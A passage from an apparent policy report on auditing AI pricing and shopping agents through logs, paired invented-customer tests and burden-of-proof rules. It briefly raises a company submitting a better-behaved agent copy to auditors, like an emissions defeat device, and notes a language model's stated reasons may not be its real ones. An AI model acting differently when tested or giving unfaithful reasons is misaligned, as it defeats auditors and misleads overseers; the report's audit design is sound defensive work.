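With such a log, Instacart could have proved that its tests were random. In the subscription shop, the log would show that the agent had compared one-click cancellation with six-screen cancellation and expected the six screens to earn €1,500 more.

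To apply the harm rule, a regulator could also use logs of random price tests to estimate the price without personalization, as Dubé and Misra did for ZipRecruiter, instead of accepting the company's figure.

An inspector still has to judge what the records mean. A log can prove that the agent never received a customer's income, but it can't rule out that the agent used a proxy for it. If the agent is a language model, the reasons it writes down may not be the real reasons for its choice. The company also controls the log, so inspectors should compare it with offers that customers have saved.

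#### Who can see the records?

Regulators can usually get access. In the United States, the FTC can demand records from a company under investigation, as it did with Instacart. It can also go to federal court if the nine companies in its current pricing study don't respond, as Smalley notes. Congress is also asking companies for information, and a September letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026) cites earlier letters to the heads of Instacart and Uber.

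In the EU, a 2017 regulation lets national consumer authorities demand data, inspect premises and make test purchases under a false identity. The proposed reform would let the Commission investigate large cross-border cases itself, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. China's market regulator examined code and technical documents in the Trip.com case.

Researchers have far fewer rights. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to study systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection. This rule could cover a big marketplace, but not a company that sells only its own subscriptions. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

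A right to see an agent's records is of little use if the agent never kept any. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, which include software that prices life and health insurance but not software that sets ordinary retail prices. Lawmakers who want to audit pricing agents would therefore have to require logs and say how long companies must keep them. Logs also contain personal data, so keeping them for a long time creates a privacy risk.

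### Testing the agent with paired customers

In a controlled test, the auditor runs a copy of the agent on pairs of invented customers who are identical except for one trait, such as wealth. A consistent difference in the offers must therefore come from that trait. This is the counterfactual price test with an outsider choosing the customers. The auditor can also reset the agent between customers so that neither learning nor past interactions affect the results.

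Pairs need fewer observations because most of what makes prices vary is the same for both customers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their prices, the number of pairs needed is

$$n_{\text{pairs}}=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma$ at 10% and $\rho$ at 0.9, detecting a 1% gap takes about 157 pairs, compared with 1,570 shoppers in each group. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same input, a single pair with different prices proves that the trait matters for those customers, but matching prices in any number of pairs can't prove that it never matters.

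The largest recent audit of this kind, *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf. It used 32 invented customers, one for each combination of five two-way traits, including wealth, employment and health. Thirteen models recommended flights, health insurance and graduate programs to them from fixed lists of 200 options. Without being told to consider wealth, eight models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier customers than to poorer ones who made the same request. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance.

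Richer travelers may prefer a better seat, so a gap in recommendations isn't necessarily harmful. *PACEShop* (2026), a benchmark for shopping assistants, is based on the idea that a good answer for one shopper can be wrong for another. Priyanshu and colleagues therefore also had customers ask for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy customers and $128 to poor ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20. Giving a maximum price in dollars nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models.

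The same audit shows that a company can't prove compliance just by removing a data field. Blocking financial information nearly closed the gap for flights. But when Priyanshu and colleagues blocked employment information instead, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance grew by 40%, apparently because the model relied more on the remaining financial signals. An auditor has to rerun the pairs after every such change.

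Small differences in a test's wording can also distort the results. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) audits which brands chatbots recommend to ten invented customers. It introduces each customer with the same sentence and changes only the description, because a change in phrasing could look like an effect of the customer's traits.

These audits tested recommendations rather than a seller's prices. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) is closer to the case of the subscription agent. It simulates a market in which an AI merchant chooses a product and price for each invented customer. It measures how well the merchant competes, but an auditor could add paired customers to the same kind of market.

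The main weakness of controlled tests is that the copy may not behave like the agent in the shop. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research on AI shopping advice uses developers' programming interfaces instead of the apps that consumers use. A company could also deliberately submit a better-behaved version, much as Volkswagen built cars that cut their emissions when they detected a test. To guard against this, an auditor can give the copy the records of some customers from the shop's log and check that it makes the same offers those customers received.

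### Who should have to prove it?

Normally, whoever accuses a company has to prove the breach. Before proposing the Digital Fairness Act, the European Commission asked for views on making the company disprove it where consumers or authorities have "disproportionate difficulty" getting the information they need, according to Osborne Clarke. BEUC wants companies to prove compliance once consumers point to possible misconduct. The DSA Observatory argues that companies should have to explain any sign of an unfair practice and disclose the relevant evidence, because the practice may be hidden in the design of the service.

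In the Instacart study, hundreds of volunteers could show that prices differed but not why. The company could have used its own records to explain the differences. The current rule gives companies a reason to keep poor records, since a company without logs has nothing to disclose.

The case against a reversal is that many suspicious results are false alarms. Suppose consumer groups audit 1,020 shops, 20 of which charge one group more than another. If the audits have 80% power and a 5% significance level, they will flag about 16 of those 20 shops, but also about 50 of the 1,000 that comply. About three-quarters of the flagged shops have done nothing wrong, and each would have to prove that personal data did not affect its prices. That is especially hard for a small shop that rents its pricing software. The retail associations complain about the costs to law-abiding shops, and a reversal would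 add to those costs.

Repeating the audit on the flagged shops removes most false alarms, leaving about 13 offenders and two or three compliant shops still flagged. A fair rule could therefore require a company to produce its logs and explain the gap only after a second audit confirms it. If the company kept no logs, the court could presume that personal data caused the gap. The regulator would still have to prove the other parts of the breach before imposing a fine. For small shops, the firm that supplies the software should have to keep the logs.

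### Could customers' own agents compare offers?

As more people shop through AI agents, those agents could do much of the auditing. If 3,140 customers' agents each recorded the price of the same product at the same moment, they could detect a 1% price gap between two equally sized groups without anyone spending an hour on screenshots. Customers would have to share a few facts about themselves, such as their age group, with whoever compares the prices. A single agent could also check a price with and without logging in, though a difference might only reflect an ordinary discount for new customers.

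The results might not apply to customers who browse for themselves. People who use shopping agents may be more sensitive to price, and a seller that recognizes an agent could offer it a lower price.

The customer's agent may also be biased. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much sellers' marketing sways AI shoppers by calculating how much more a product can cost before its marketing no longer offsets the higher price. The agents it tested also strongly favored whatever appeared first. In the audit by Priyanshu and colleagues, sellers offered every customer the same flights at the same prices, and the customers' own agents produced the differences. Agents that look for unequal treatment should therefore record each seller's full list of offers before they rank or filter it. Otherwise the comparison could attribute to a seller a gap that the customers' agents created.
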